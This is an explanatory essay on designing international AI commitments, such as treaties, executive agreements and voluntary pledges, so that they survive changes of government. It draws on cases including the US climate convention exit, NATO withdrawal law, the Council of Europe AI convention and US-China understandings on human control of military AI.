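# How international AI commitments can be designed to survive changes of government

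## How governments make AI commitments and how their successors undo them

An international AI commitment is a promise by one government to others about what it will or will not do on artificial intelligence. In November 2023, for example, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, promising to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI models. Several of them then set up AI institutes, government bodies that test such models and develop standards for them. Some of those institutes signed memoranda with one another.

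Most of the governments that made these commitments face regular elections. A turnover, meaning a change of the leader or party in charge, brings in people who did not make the commitment and may have campaigned against it. They can reverse it, which means withdrawing from it, repealing the law or order behind it, cutting its funding, changing the mission of the body that carries it out, or simply not complying. A commitment's durability is how long it stays in force and governments keep acting on it.

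### The commitment problem

The prospect of a new government can weaken an AI agreement before that government takes office. Suppose two governments agree to open their AI laboratories to each other's inspectors. The deal suits both today, but neither can make its successor want to keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and partners who foresee it offer less in return for a promise.

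The yearly chance that a government will reverse a commitment, which researchers call the hazard, can determine whether a partner accepts it. Suppose a partner gives up five units of money, secrecy and political effort by opening its laboratories, and gains one unit for each year the other side complies. The partner benefits only if it expects more than five years of compliance. If the hazard is one in ten, the arrangement lasts ten years on average and is worth having. If it is one in four, the arrangement lasts four years on average, and a sensible partner refuses or offers to do less. Doing less usually means reducing the commitment's depth, which is how far it requires a state to act differently from how it would have acted anyway. Opening laboratories is awkward in AI because a state that has shown its models to foreign inspectors cannot take the knowledge back.

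The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody can count the agreements that governments never tried to negotiate. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports a survey experiment on about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. Some respondents read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy, others read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither. Reading about policy disagreement made people about 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically clear effect. Myrick takes this to mean that foreigners worry more about American policy changing with each election than about hostility between the parties.

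The effects were small, around a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the respondents were members of the public, who do not negotiate agreements. The result also fits only part of the theory. Turnover threatens existing commitments as well as new ones, but respondents became warier of new partnerships without measurably losing confidence in existing American commitments.

A friendlier government may not repair the damage by itself. A survey across several countries by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, which Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarised in 2026, found that public polarisation undermines trust in the United States whichever party holds the White House or Congress. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, locates the harm more narrowly, arguing that a state that leaves a treaty mainly damages its relations with the treaty's other members, who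 then ratify fewer agreements with it. If that is right, a state that left an AI agreement would chiefly damage its relations with the other parties to that agreement.

An approaching election can also make a deal more likely. A government that expects a tougher counterpart next year has a reason to settle now, because any renegotiation would start from the existing agreement.

### The legal forms, and two meanings of "treaty"

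The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A protocol or an exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith and may not use their domestic law to excuse a breach. A state can consent by signature alone if the treaty allows this. Otherwise it signs first and ratifies later. Between the two, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

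American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly, to mean only an agreement that has received the Senate's consent, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide written for Congress. Every other binding agreement is an "executive agreement", a term that does not exist in international law, as Nyarko notes in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. Both kinds carry the same legal obligation to a foreign partner, but within the United States they differ in who must agree to them and, to some extent, in who can end them.

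| Form in the United States | Who must consent | Binding under international law? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | In modern practice the president alone, though the courts have not settled the point |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and simple majorities of both houses of Congress | Yes | Disputed; presidents claim the power unless Congress has restricted it by statute |
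| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | The president |
| Voluntary pledge | The president, or a department or agency | No | The president |

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement after the negotiations, as it did with the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, or authorise a whole class of agreements in advance, as a 2018 law did for data-sharing with foreign governments. Advance authorisation is much more common, according to Nyarko. A sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, must rest on the president's own constitutional powers. An executive agreement can also rest on authority granted by an earlier ratified treaty. Scholars whom Mulligan cites estimate that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90% of the binding agreements the United States has entered.

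A voluntary pledge creates no legal obligation between states. Such pledges include declarations, memoranda and promises that companies make to governments. Most of what governments have promised one another on AI takes this form, which is also common in other fields. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) compiles more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements and argues that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, links the shift to polarisation, because presidents who cannot expect a two-thirds Senate vote choose forms that do not need one. Those forms are easier to leave, which in the long run makes the country look less reliable and so worsens the commitment problem.

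The United States needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate to join a treaty, but not to leave one. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for the next century presidents and legislators shared the power to terminate treaties. During the twentieth century presidents began leaving them on their own. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department argued in a legal opinion that Congress could not even make the president wait 120 days before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, an arms-control agreement. That opinion binds only the executive branch, and some scholars think it overstates the president's power. Still, a country relying on an American treaty today should not count on a comparable vote being needed for the United States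 to withdraw.

Most countries have no such double system. Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, compared the constitutions in force in 2007 and found only five countries besides the United States that require a legislative supermajority to ratify treaties in general: Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, Micronesia and the Philippines. In 124 states the voting threshold for a treaty was the same as for an ordinary law. The contrast is smaller in practice. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, a survey of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, shows that many of them also let the executive conclude binding agreements without parliament, usually within significant limits. Ratification gives a partner better evidence of cross-party support in the United States, where a treaty has nearly always won votes from both parties. Where a simple majority is enough, a government can often ratify with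 its own supporters alone, without any commitment from the opposition that may replace it.

### Four tests of survival

A commitment can survive a change of government in some respects but not others: whether it is still formally in force, whether the body that carries it out still has staff and money, whether the government is still doing what it promised, and whether the content is still what the partners originally accepted.

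Congress, for instance, can pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty inside the United States. The treaty would remain in force internationally, and the country would be in breach of an obligation it still owes its partners, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains. An AI institute can keep its building and budget while a new minister gives it different work, so that it passes the funding test but fails the test of content. A declaration can stay on a foreign ministry's website for years after officials have stopped working on it.

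An agreement can also end while its substance carries on. *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"* (Cohen, 2019) summarises the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's argument that states often write short agreements on purpose and replace each with an updated one. Counting each termination as a failure would misrepresent this steady cooperation. Cohen also cautions that long-lived agreements may last because they require so little. A commitment can survive many elections if it only requires what governments would have done anyway.

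Researchers still tend to measure how long an agreement formally lasts rather than whether governments comply with it. Nyarko notes that an agreement's dates are objective, while compliance is hard to define, verify and compare between, for example, a tax agreement and an arms-reduction treaty. The difference between the two measures matters a good deal for AI because so many of the commitments are pledges, which governments can stop honouring without formally terminating them.

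### Routes of reversal

A new government has a choice of methods, and the list below runs roughly from the most visible to the least.

- It can withdraw formally. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN agency whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.
- It can repeal the domestic measure that gave a promise its force. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government.
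- It can persuade the legislature to override the commitment at home. Congress could, for example, forbid a federal AI institute to share test results that an agreement had promised to foreign partners.
- It can refuse to renew. The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and both declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, after each had changed government.
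- It can change the mission. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new set of priorities.
- It can cut the money. Britain's Labour government, a month after taking office in 2024, shelved £1.3 billion of computing and AI projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced, though these were domestic plans and not promises to other states.
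- It can leave a predecessor's work unfinished. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 and left office four months later without having ratified it.
- It can neglect the commitment. Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris summit would not include the AI Safety Institute's technical staff, a decision that required no notice to anyone.

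Legal form mainly affects the methods at the top of the list. A treaty can require a state to give notice and wait before leaving, which sometimes gives a new government time to reverse the decision. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization provides for one year's notice of withdrawal. The first Trump administration gave notice in 2020, and President Biden rescinded it before the year was up. Trump ordered a withdrawal again in 2025, so the notice period delayed the exit by about four years. Such clauses don't prevent a government from cutting an institute's budget or changing who attends a summit.

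### Six remedies and three disputes

Proposals for making AI commitments last fall into six groups. The first would use ratified treaties, the most binding form of commitment, so that leaving is public and difficult. The second would use executive agreements and voluntary pledges, which governments can conclude quickly, while the technology is still developing, and revise as it changes. The third would establish AI institutes by statute rather than by ministerial or presidential decision, so that a successor would have to win a vote to abolish them. The fourth would seek support from more than one party before a government signs anything. The fifth would rely on multilateral bodies and industry practice, since an international secretariat or a company's testing routine can continue when one government loses interest. The sixth is hedging, in which partner states that expect reversals arrange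 their affairs so that they lose less when another state drops out.

The supporters of these remedies disagree about three things. The first is whether legal form helps a commitment last. Nyarko found that American treaties tend to outlive executive agreements, but that may be because presidents reserve treaties for the promises they are surest of. The second is how to read the record of the AI commitments of 2023 and 2024, which looks much better on some of the four tests than on others. The third is whether durability is desirable. A government that binds its successors also binds the voters who elect them, on a technology it may have misunderstood, so some would rather give every commitment a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless governments renew it.

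## The case for ratified treaties

Supporters of ratified treaties want governments to put their AI promises into binding agreements and take them through full domestic approval. Ratification is slow and uses up political favours, which supporters count as an advantage because a government that planned to drop the promise would be unlikely to go to the trouble. Political scientists call this a costly signal. Ratification also gives legislators a stake in the treaty, so a senator who voted for it and defended the vote at home has some reason to object when a later president wants to leave. Leaving is also public, because the new government has to send written notice, usually has to wait, and meanwhile faces questions from the treaty's other members.

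The signalling argument does not cover changes of government. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) points out that even an honest signal from today's leader is no guide to what the next one will want. Any protection against a successor has to come from legislators or from the rules on withdrawal. The paper also examines the foreign relations rules of 108 countries over nearly two centuries and finds that legal tradition and colonial history explain most of them, while the wish to look credible explains rather little. A demanding ratification procedure is therefore mostly inherited, though it may still make a country's promises more believable.

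### How a state leaves a treaty

*Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Bradley 2018) cites an estimate by Barbara Koremenos that about 70% of modern treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The clause in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which countries negotiate over greenhouse gases, is fairly typical. A party may not give notice of withdrawal during its first three years of membership. After that it can write to the UN Secretary-General at any time, without needing anyone's agreement, and its membership ends one year after the letter arrives or on a later date given in the letter.

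Treaties that let a state leave commonly require six months' or a year's notice, and most notices give no reasons (Helfer 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*). The state keeps its obligations until the notice period ends and can withdraw the notice before then. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

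Exit clauses, even in a treaty meant to last, are usually defended on the grounds that states join more readily when they know they can leave, while conditions on leaving discourage them from doing so lightly. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, adds that leaving differs from cheating. A state that secretly breaks an AI treaty might go on inspecting its partners' laboratories while hiding its own work, whereas a state that gives notice warns the others and gives up the benefits of membership. Open withdrawal is better for the partners, but it also weakens the claim that concern for reputation keeps governments in treaties, since a government that leaves by the agreed procedure can say that it kept its word.

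The initial ban on giving notice can matter more than the notice period. The 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets, has the same three-year ban and one-year notice. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but his government could not give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost, as Carbon Brief recounts in *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the return took effect 30 days later, so the United States was outside the agreement for about three and a half months.

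This is limited evidence for ratification. The United States had joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, so the protection came from the exit clause, which negotiators can put into any binding agreement. That protection was also temporary, because once a country has been a member for more than three years, a new president can give notice on the first day in office and withdraw a year later. A notice period longer than a presidential term would close the gap, but few governments would accept being bound for that long by rules on a technology that changes as fast as AI.

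### Who can give notice for the United States

Bradley sets out why most American scholars accept that the president can give notice of withdrawal alone. Presidents have ended dozens of treaties by themselves since the Taiwan case of 1979, mostly without complaint, and courts give weight to long practice. The country needs the president's agreement to make a treaty, so arguably it also needs that agreement to keep one. Presidents can also dismiss officials whom the Senate confirmed. A practical argument, which would apply to AI, is that a president who discovers that a partner is breaking an agreement may need to threaten withdrawal quickly, and the threat is weaker if Congress has to vote first.

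Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Under this "mirror principle", a president could end a genuine sole executive agreement alone but would need legislators' consent to leave a treaty. No court has squarely adopted the principle, so a foreign government cannot yet rely on it.

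Congress has written a similar rule into law for one treaty. A 2023 statute, codified as *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, forbids the president to suspend, terminate or withdraw from NATO's founding treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it. It appears to be the first law to prohibit a president from unilaterally leaving a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Marco Rubio, who as a senator was one of its two main sponsors, is now Trump's Secretary of State.

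The statute may be tested. In April 2026 Trump told Reuters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO (Arab News, *Can Trump pull the US out of NATO?*). His lawyers could cite the Justice Department's 2020 opinion that Congress may not restrict the president's power to withdraw. Bradley told CNN (2026) that he thought this argument weak, even though he defends the president's power to withdraw when Congress has said nothing.

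Getting a court to rule may be harder than winning the legal argument. American courts hear a case only from someone who has personally suffered an injury, and the executive branch itself handles most of the country's dealings with NATO. At a July 2026 meeting that Brookings summarised in *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), lawyers and congressional staff looked for possible plaintiffs. They suggested the Americans who work directly for NATO, who may number fewer than 100, and defence companies with NATO contracts, which are reluctant to sue the administration. A bolder suggestion was that 34 senators sue together, on the ground that 34 votes would have been enough to block the treaty. An earlier draft of the statute included language on suing the president, but its sponsors dropped it to save the rest.

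A court victory might not save NATO either. One participant reported that European governments worry less about a formal exit than about the United States leaving key posts empty and blocking decisions. The treaty requires so little of its members from day to day that an administration could obey a court order to stay in and still badly weaken the alliance. An AI treaty would be less exposed to this if its duties were specific, because it is easier to tell whether a government has admitted inspectors by a set date than whether it is being a good ally.

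### Countries where parliament must approve an exit

Elsewhere, the law sometimes gives legislators a firmer role. Of the 190 written constitutions that Helfer (2019) considers, 43 contain rules on leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. About a dozen countries have such rules in statutes or regulations. In most of the others, the law is unclear and the executive usually decides. The trend is towards more legislative control. *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* records several countries that have recently stopped their governments from leaving treaties without parliament.

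Courts have imposed the same requirement in two well-known cases. In one, South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The Democratic Alliance, the largest minority party in parliament, sued, and in February 2017 the High Court found the notice unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it first (Library of Congress, 2017). The judges reasoned that if parliament decides whether a treaty binds the country, the government cannot undo that decision by itself. The government then revoked the notice, and South Africa remained a member.

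In Britain, by contrast, withdrawal went ahead after a vote in Parliament. After voters chose in June 2016 to leave the European Union, Prime Minister Theresa May intended to give notice without such a vote. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *Miller* that she needed one. Parliament approved the withdrawal, and she sent the notice on 29 March, about two months after the ruling.

The *Miller* result is probably the better guide to what happens after a change of government. In a parliamentary system, a new government normally has a majority, which can vote to leave a treaty if it wants to. A parliamentary vote is a more serious obstacle for a minority government, a divided coalition, or a government that needs more than a simple majority to withdraw.

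Foreign partners face another difficulty, because a withdrawal notice from a head of government or foreign minister generally takes effect in international law even if it violates that country's constitution. Helfer gives the example of Venezuela, whose exit from the American Convention on Human Rights in 2012–2013 violated its constitution but was valid under international law. The South African court could help the other members of the Rome Statute because it ruled eight months before the notice period ended. Parliament's right to vote on an exit therefore protects partners better when the treaty's notice period is long enough for judges to enforce that right.

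### The American exit from the climate convention

The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992 by 92 votes to none, but on 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave it, along with 65 other international bodies. No other country has left the convention. The formal notice took effect on 27 February, and the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the end of American membership.

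Trump did not consult the Senate. Nearly all the senators who voted on the treaty in 1992 had left by then, so few people in Congress had a personal stake in defending it. Legislators' sense of ownership may protect a treaty from the next president, but there is less reason to expect it to last for 34 years.

The United States had also stopped complying long before it gave notice. In 2025 it failed to report its emissions as the convention requires, paid nothing towards the budget and sent no delegation to meetings. The French negotiator Paul Watkinson told Carbon Brief that in some ways the country had already suspended its participation. It remained formally bound for more than a year after it stopped complying, and nobody in the United States or abroad could do much about it.

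Most specialists expect the US exit from the UN climate treaty to stand. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) notes that Congress had passed no law like the NATO statute to prevent it, and that courts have avoided such disputes before. But Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School considers it an open legal question whether a president acting alone can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty.

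Experts disagree more sharply about whether a later president would need another Senate vote to rejoin. International law makes rejoining easy. Membership of the convention starts 90 days after a state files the necessary document, and membership of the Paris Agreement can follow 30 days later, so a president who takes office in January 2029 could bring the United States back into both within about 120 days.

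Jean Galbraith of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the United States could rejoin the UN climate convention without a new Senate vote, because the Senate's 1992 consent still stands. Nevitt and Patel agree, since nothing in the 1992 resolution limits it to a single unbroken period of membership. Oona Hathaway adds that presidents withdrew the United States from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and that later presidents rejoined both on their own authority. Some participants in the Brookings meeting doubted that these precedents apply, because Congress had separately authorised presidents to join those organisations. Joanna Depledge, a researcher at Cambridge, believes that a new Senate vote would be necessary and that there is therefore "no way back now". No court has ruled on the question, and Congress could stop a future president from relying on the 1992 resolution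 by cancelling it.

If Depledge is right, ratification can make an AI commitment more fragile over several changes of government, because one president can end it with a letter but restoring it takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement, which never went to the Senate, in 30 days. If Galbraith is right, the Senate's original consent survives a withdrawal, and a later president who supports the treaty can rejoin without a new vote. The Senate could remove much of the doubt by stating in its resolution on an AI treaty that its consent continues after a withdrawal. Partners would still have to deal with a country that leaves and rejoins, which Nevitt and Patel consider damaging to American credibility in itself.

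### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed that day. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe, this includes assessing risks, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and giving them a way to challenge decisions based on one. Representatives of the parties are to meet regularly to review compliance.

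The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and so far it has one. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June.

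Some websites report more ratifications of the Council of Europe's AI convention than a government treaty record shows. An update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) states that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed only the EU's ratification and no date of entry into force. It does not list France as a separate signatory.

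The United States is still listed as a signatory, but it had not ratified the treaty, so the incoming administration had nothing to withdraw from. The EU ratified 20 months after signing, and a similar delay in the United States would take up nearly half of a presidential term.

The convention is also fairly shallow. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions cover much of what governments most want to know about each other's advanced AI. Parties can also choose how to treat private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

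The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which was already law when the EU signed. The Act sets a higher standard than the convention does, according to European Interest. The EU's ratification may well last, but largely because the convention requires the EU to do so little that is new. A treaty that opened laboratories to foreign inspectors would require far more, and there is no reason to expect governments to ratify it any faster.

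### Whether the votes exist

The most common objection in the United States is that a treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators attend, so 34 can block it. The Senate approved the climate convention when environmental policy divided the parties much less. A treaty's durability doesn't help partners if it never takes effect, and a president who holds out for a treaty on AI may finish the term with no agreement at all.

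Supporters of binding agreements reply that the president can instead use a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only simple majorities in both houses. The United States joined NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, this way in 1993. Opponents argued in court that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, but they lost. Hathaway concluded in a 2008 study that the two forms are almost always interchangeable.

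The reply is legally sound but understates the political difficulty. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate unless Congress has set up a special procedure, which it has often done for trade agreements but not for AI. If Congress created one for AI, a party that controlled both chambers could approve an agreement without the opposition, and foreign partners would then learn very little from the vote about the people most likely to take over next.

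Scholars also dispute whether a president could withdraw from such an agreement without Congress. John Yoo and others say the president could not, because Congress approved the agreement by statute and only Congress can repeal a statute. On that view, these agreements would be harder to leave than treaties, even though they are easier to join. Bradley finds this implausible. He argues that NAFTA was an international agreement with an ordinary six-month withdrawal clause, and that if presidents can use such clauses in treaties, they can also use them in agreements like NAFTA.

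Even on Bradley's view, the domestic law that carries out an agreement can outlast it. A president who withdrew from NAFTA could not have repealed the act of Congress that implemented it. Some implementing acts contain a clause that ends them when the agreement ends, as the one for the trade agreement with South Korea does. Congress could leave such a clause out of an act on AI, so that any duty on American developers to report safety tests would continue after a withdrawal.

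Congress could also put a restriction like the NATO one into the act that approves the agreement. A later Congress and president could repeal the restriction together. But a president who wanted to leave while Congress still supported the agreement would have to defy a statute, which leaving the climate convention did not require.

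## The case for executive agreements and voluntary pledges

A president who lacks the votes for a treaty can still make executive agreements and voluntary pledges with other governments, and supporters think these usually suit AI better than treaties do. Officials can finish a memorandum in months, and its parties can rewrite it when the technology changes. Companies can join a pledge, and so can rival states that would refuse a treaty. Finally, a quiet technical arrangement may survive a hostile successor because few politicians have heard of it and it offers little to denounce in public.

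A sole executive agreement is harder to use for AI than a non-binding pledge, because it must rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Bradley and colleagues explain that most commentators limit these powers to matters such as recognising foreign governments or settling claims. Testing AI models does not obviously fall under them. The executive branch maintains, however, that it can make non-binding agreements on practically any topic. Unless Congress or an earlier treaty has authorised a binding agreement, a president who wants a quick agreement on AI will probably have to settle for a pledge.

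### Speed and revision

An American agency needs the State Department's approval before it negotiates a binding agreement and again before it concludes one. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that, for a non-binding agreement, the agency emails the treaty office, which replies that the text is fine or that "shall" should become "intend to".

Foreign agencies can have even less choice. An official at the American nuclear regulator said that many of its partners, including those in Canada, Australia and India, can sign only non-binding arrangements at agency level. Binding ones have to go higher up in the government, which can take years. AI institutes are agencies of this sort, so insisting on binding agreements would probably stop much of their cooperation.

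Pledges are often more formal than the name suggests. Of the formal non-binding agreements that Bradley and colleagues collected, 58% have a procedure for amendments and 65% have a clause on termination or withdrawal, which is not far below Koremenos's estimate for treaties. A partner cannot enforce a notice period in a pledge, but a new government can at least learn from the clause what its predecessor considered a decent way to leave.

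Governments can also combine binding and non-binding commitments. The Pentagon sometimes signs a binding "chapeau" agreement that settles matters such as liability and property rights, then adds non-binding annexes for particular programmes. Two AI institutes could similarly sign a binding agreement on the confidentiality of test results and add a non-binding annex, revised every few months, on which models to test and how.

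### How common non-binding agreements have become

Nobody had a full list of American non-binding agreements, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases. The first contains more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, mostly from the published records of the White House and the State Department. The second contains more than 2,400 formal agreements, which look much like treaties, with numbered sections and signatures. To find these, the researchers examined 82 agencies and offices, but only 11 had substantial collections online. They then filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, which had been among the least responsive.

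The number of formal non-binding agreements rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s, while the number of binding ones declined. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama about five, and executive agreements fell from 257 a year to 148. By 2016, when the comparison ends, an incomplete count of non-binding agreements was beginning to exceed the complete count of binding ones.

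Some of the rise may come from better record-keeping, since agencies are less likely to have digitised their older agreements. But nearly all the officials the researchers interviewed said their agencies were relying more on non-binding agreements, and most of the foreign experts they surveyed reported the same in their own countries. One respondent said 70% of the agreements Mexico's foreign ministry now reviews are non-binding. The true American total is certainly higher than the databases show. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 relevant documents and had handed over only several hundred when the study ended.

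### Why they escape scrutiny

A 1972 law requires the executive branch to report its binding agreements to Congress. The State Department read the law as excluding non-binding agreements, which gave agencies a reason to prefer them. In 2022 Congress narrowed this gap by requiring the executive branch, starting in September 2023, to report and publish non-binding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy, along with any that the senior members of the two foreign affairs committees request.

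Bradley and colleagues consider the new law too narrow. The State Department decides what counts as significant, and its digest of significant legal developments included only 112 formal non-binding agreements between 1989 and 2019, while the database has more than 2,300. The law also exempts every non-binding agreement made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding between two defence ministries about military AI could stay hidden from Congress, the public and even the State Department.

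Binding executive agreements have not been very open either. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) found that the State Department was publishing fewer than half of those it reported to Congress.

Secrecy can help an agreement survive a change of government, because a successor cannot campaign against something that nobody knows about. But it also keeps legislators from defending the agreement, and new officials may drop it without realising that it exists. This last risk is real, because most of the agencies that the researchers approached had no central file of their non-binding agreements.

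### Two understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China have made two promises about human control of military technology, under different American presidents. After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, each government published its own summary, and both summaries recorded that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise consisted of these matching passages, although Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, calls it a signed agreement.

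The second promise came out of President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

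In China's more general account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

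The second promise arguably continues the first. Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so a government that kept the 2026 promise would have to keep a human in that decision too. A year before Shenzhen, Werbach had also predicted some continuity, identifying the safety of the most advanced AI as the one area of cooperation with China that remained open under both presidents.

But the change in the American wording could matter, because an officer who watches a screen while software chooses the targets is involved in the decision without necessarily controlling it. As Bessent describes it, the new promise covers far more decisions than the old one but may require less of each government. The idea seems to have survived the change of president, but neither government has published a text that renews the 2024 commitment.

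The lack of a written text is itself a weakness. Bradley and colleagues argue that agencies gain from writing their agreements down, because a shared text guides their staff and their successors. The next American president will have only a television interview and China's general statement, and officials who want to continue the policy will first have to work out what it was. Xi was at both meetings, so China may well remember the American promise better than the American government does.

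Both promises also concern a relatively easy case. Werbach compares AI safety to the Cold War, when the two superpowers agreed that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be a disaster for both. He expects much less agreement on uses of AI that have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit, because neither country is likely to give them up.

After an earlier summit, in September 2026, the United States also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A light agreement suits such a channel because both countries would want a warning about an AI system that had got out of control. Bradley and colleagues note that legal force matters less where the parties' interests converge and they only need to coordinate.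 The more likely danger is that a new administration would leave the channel in place but assign nobody to answer it. Regular test messages would reveal that quickly.

Supporters also hope that such arrangements will lead to stronger ones. An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division described non-binding agreements as "trust-building exercises". The division used them with China, India and Russia and might later follow them with binding agreements. That can take a long time. In 2021 the United States had binding competition agreements with seven countries, but not with China.

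### The Paris Call

Companies cannot join a treaty between states, but they can sign a declaration alongside governments. National leaders and AI companies signed one, the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. The version on the Dutch government's website, published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

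Without setting any deadlines, the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and the developers among them promised to put in place ways to shut down their models, including during training.

The promise on outside testing is weaker still. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise by carrying on as before. The signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether a mechanism for sharing warnings about serious incidents would help. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, and the text supports that criticism on these points.

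A new government would find little to repudiate in the Call, largely because it commits governments to so little. The promise to publish evaluation findings is the most useful part for testing durability, since outsiders can check whether the findings appear. The Call also shows how easily a country can return to a process that requires no ratification vote. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 but signed the Call 21 months later.

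### Autonomous weapons and the choice of form

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not yet decided whether to make them legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

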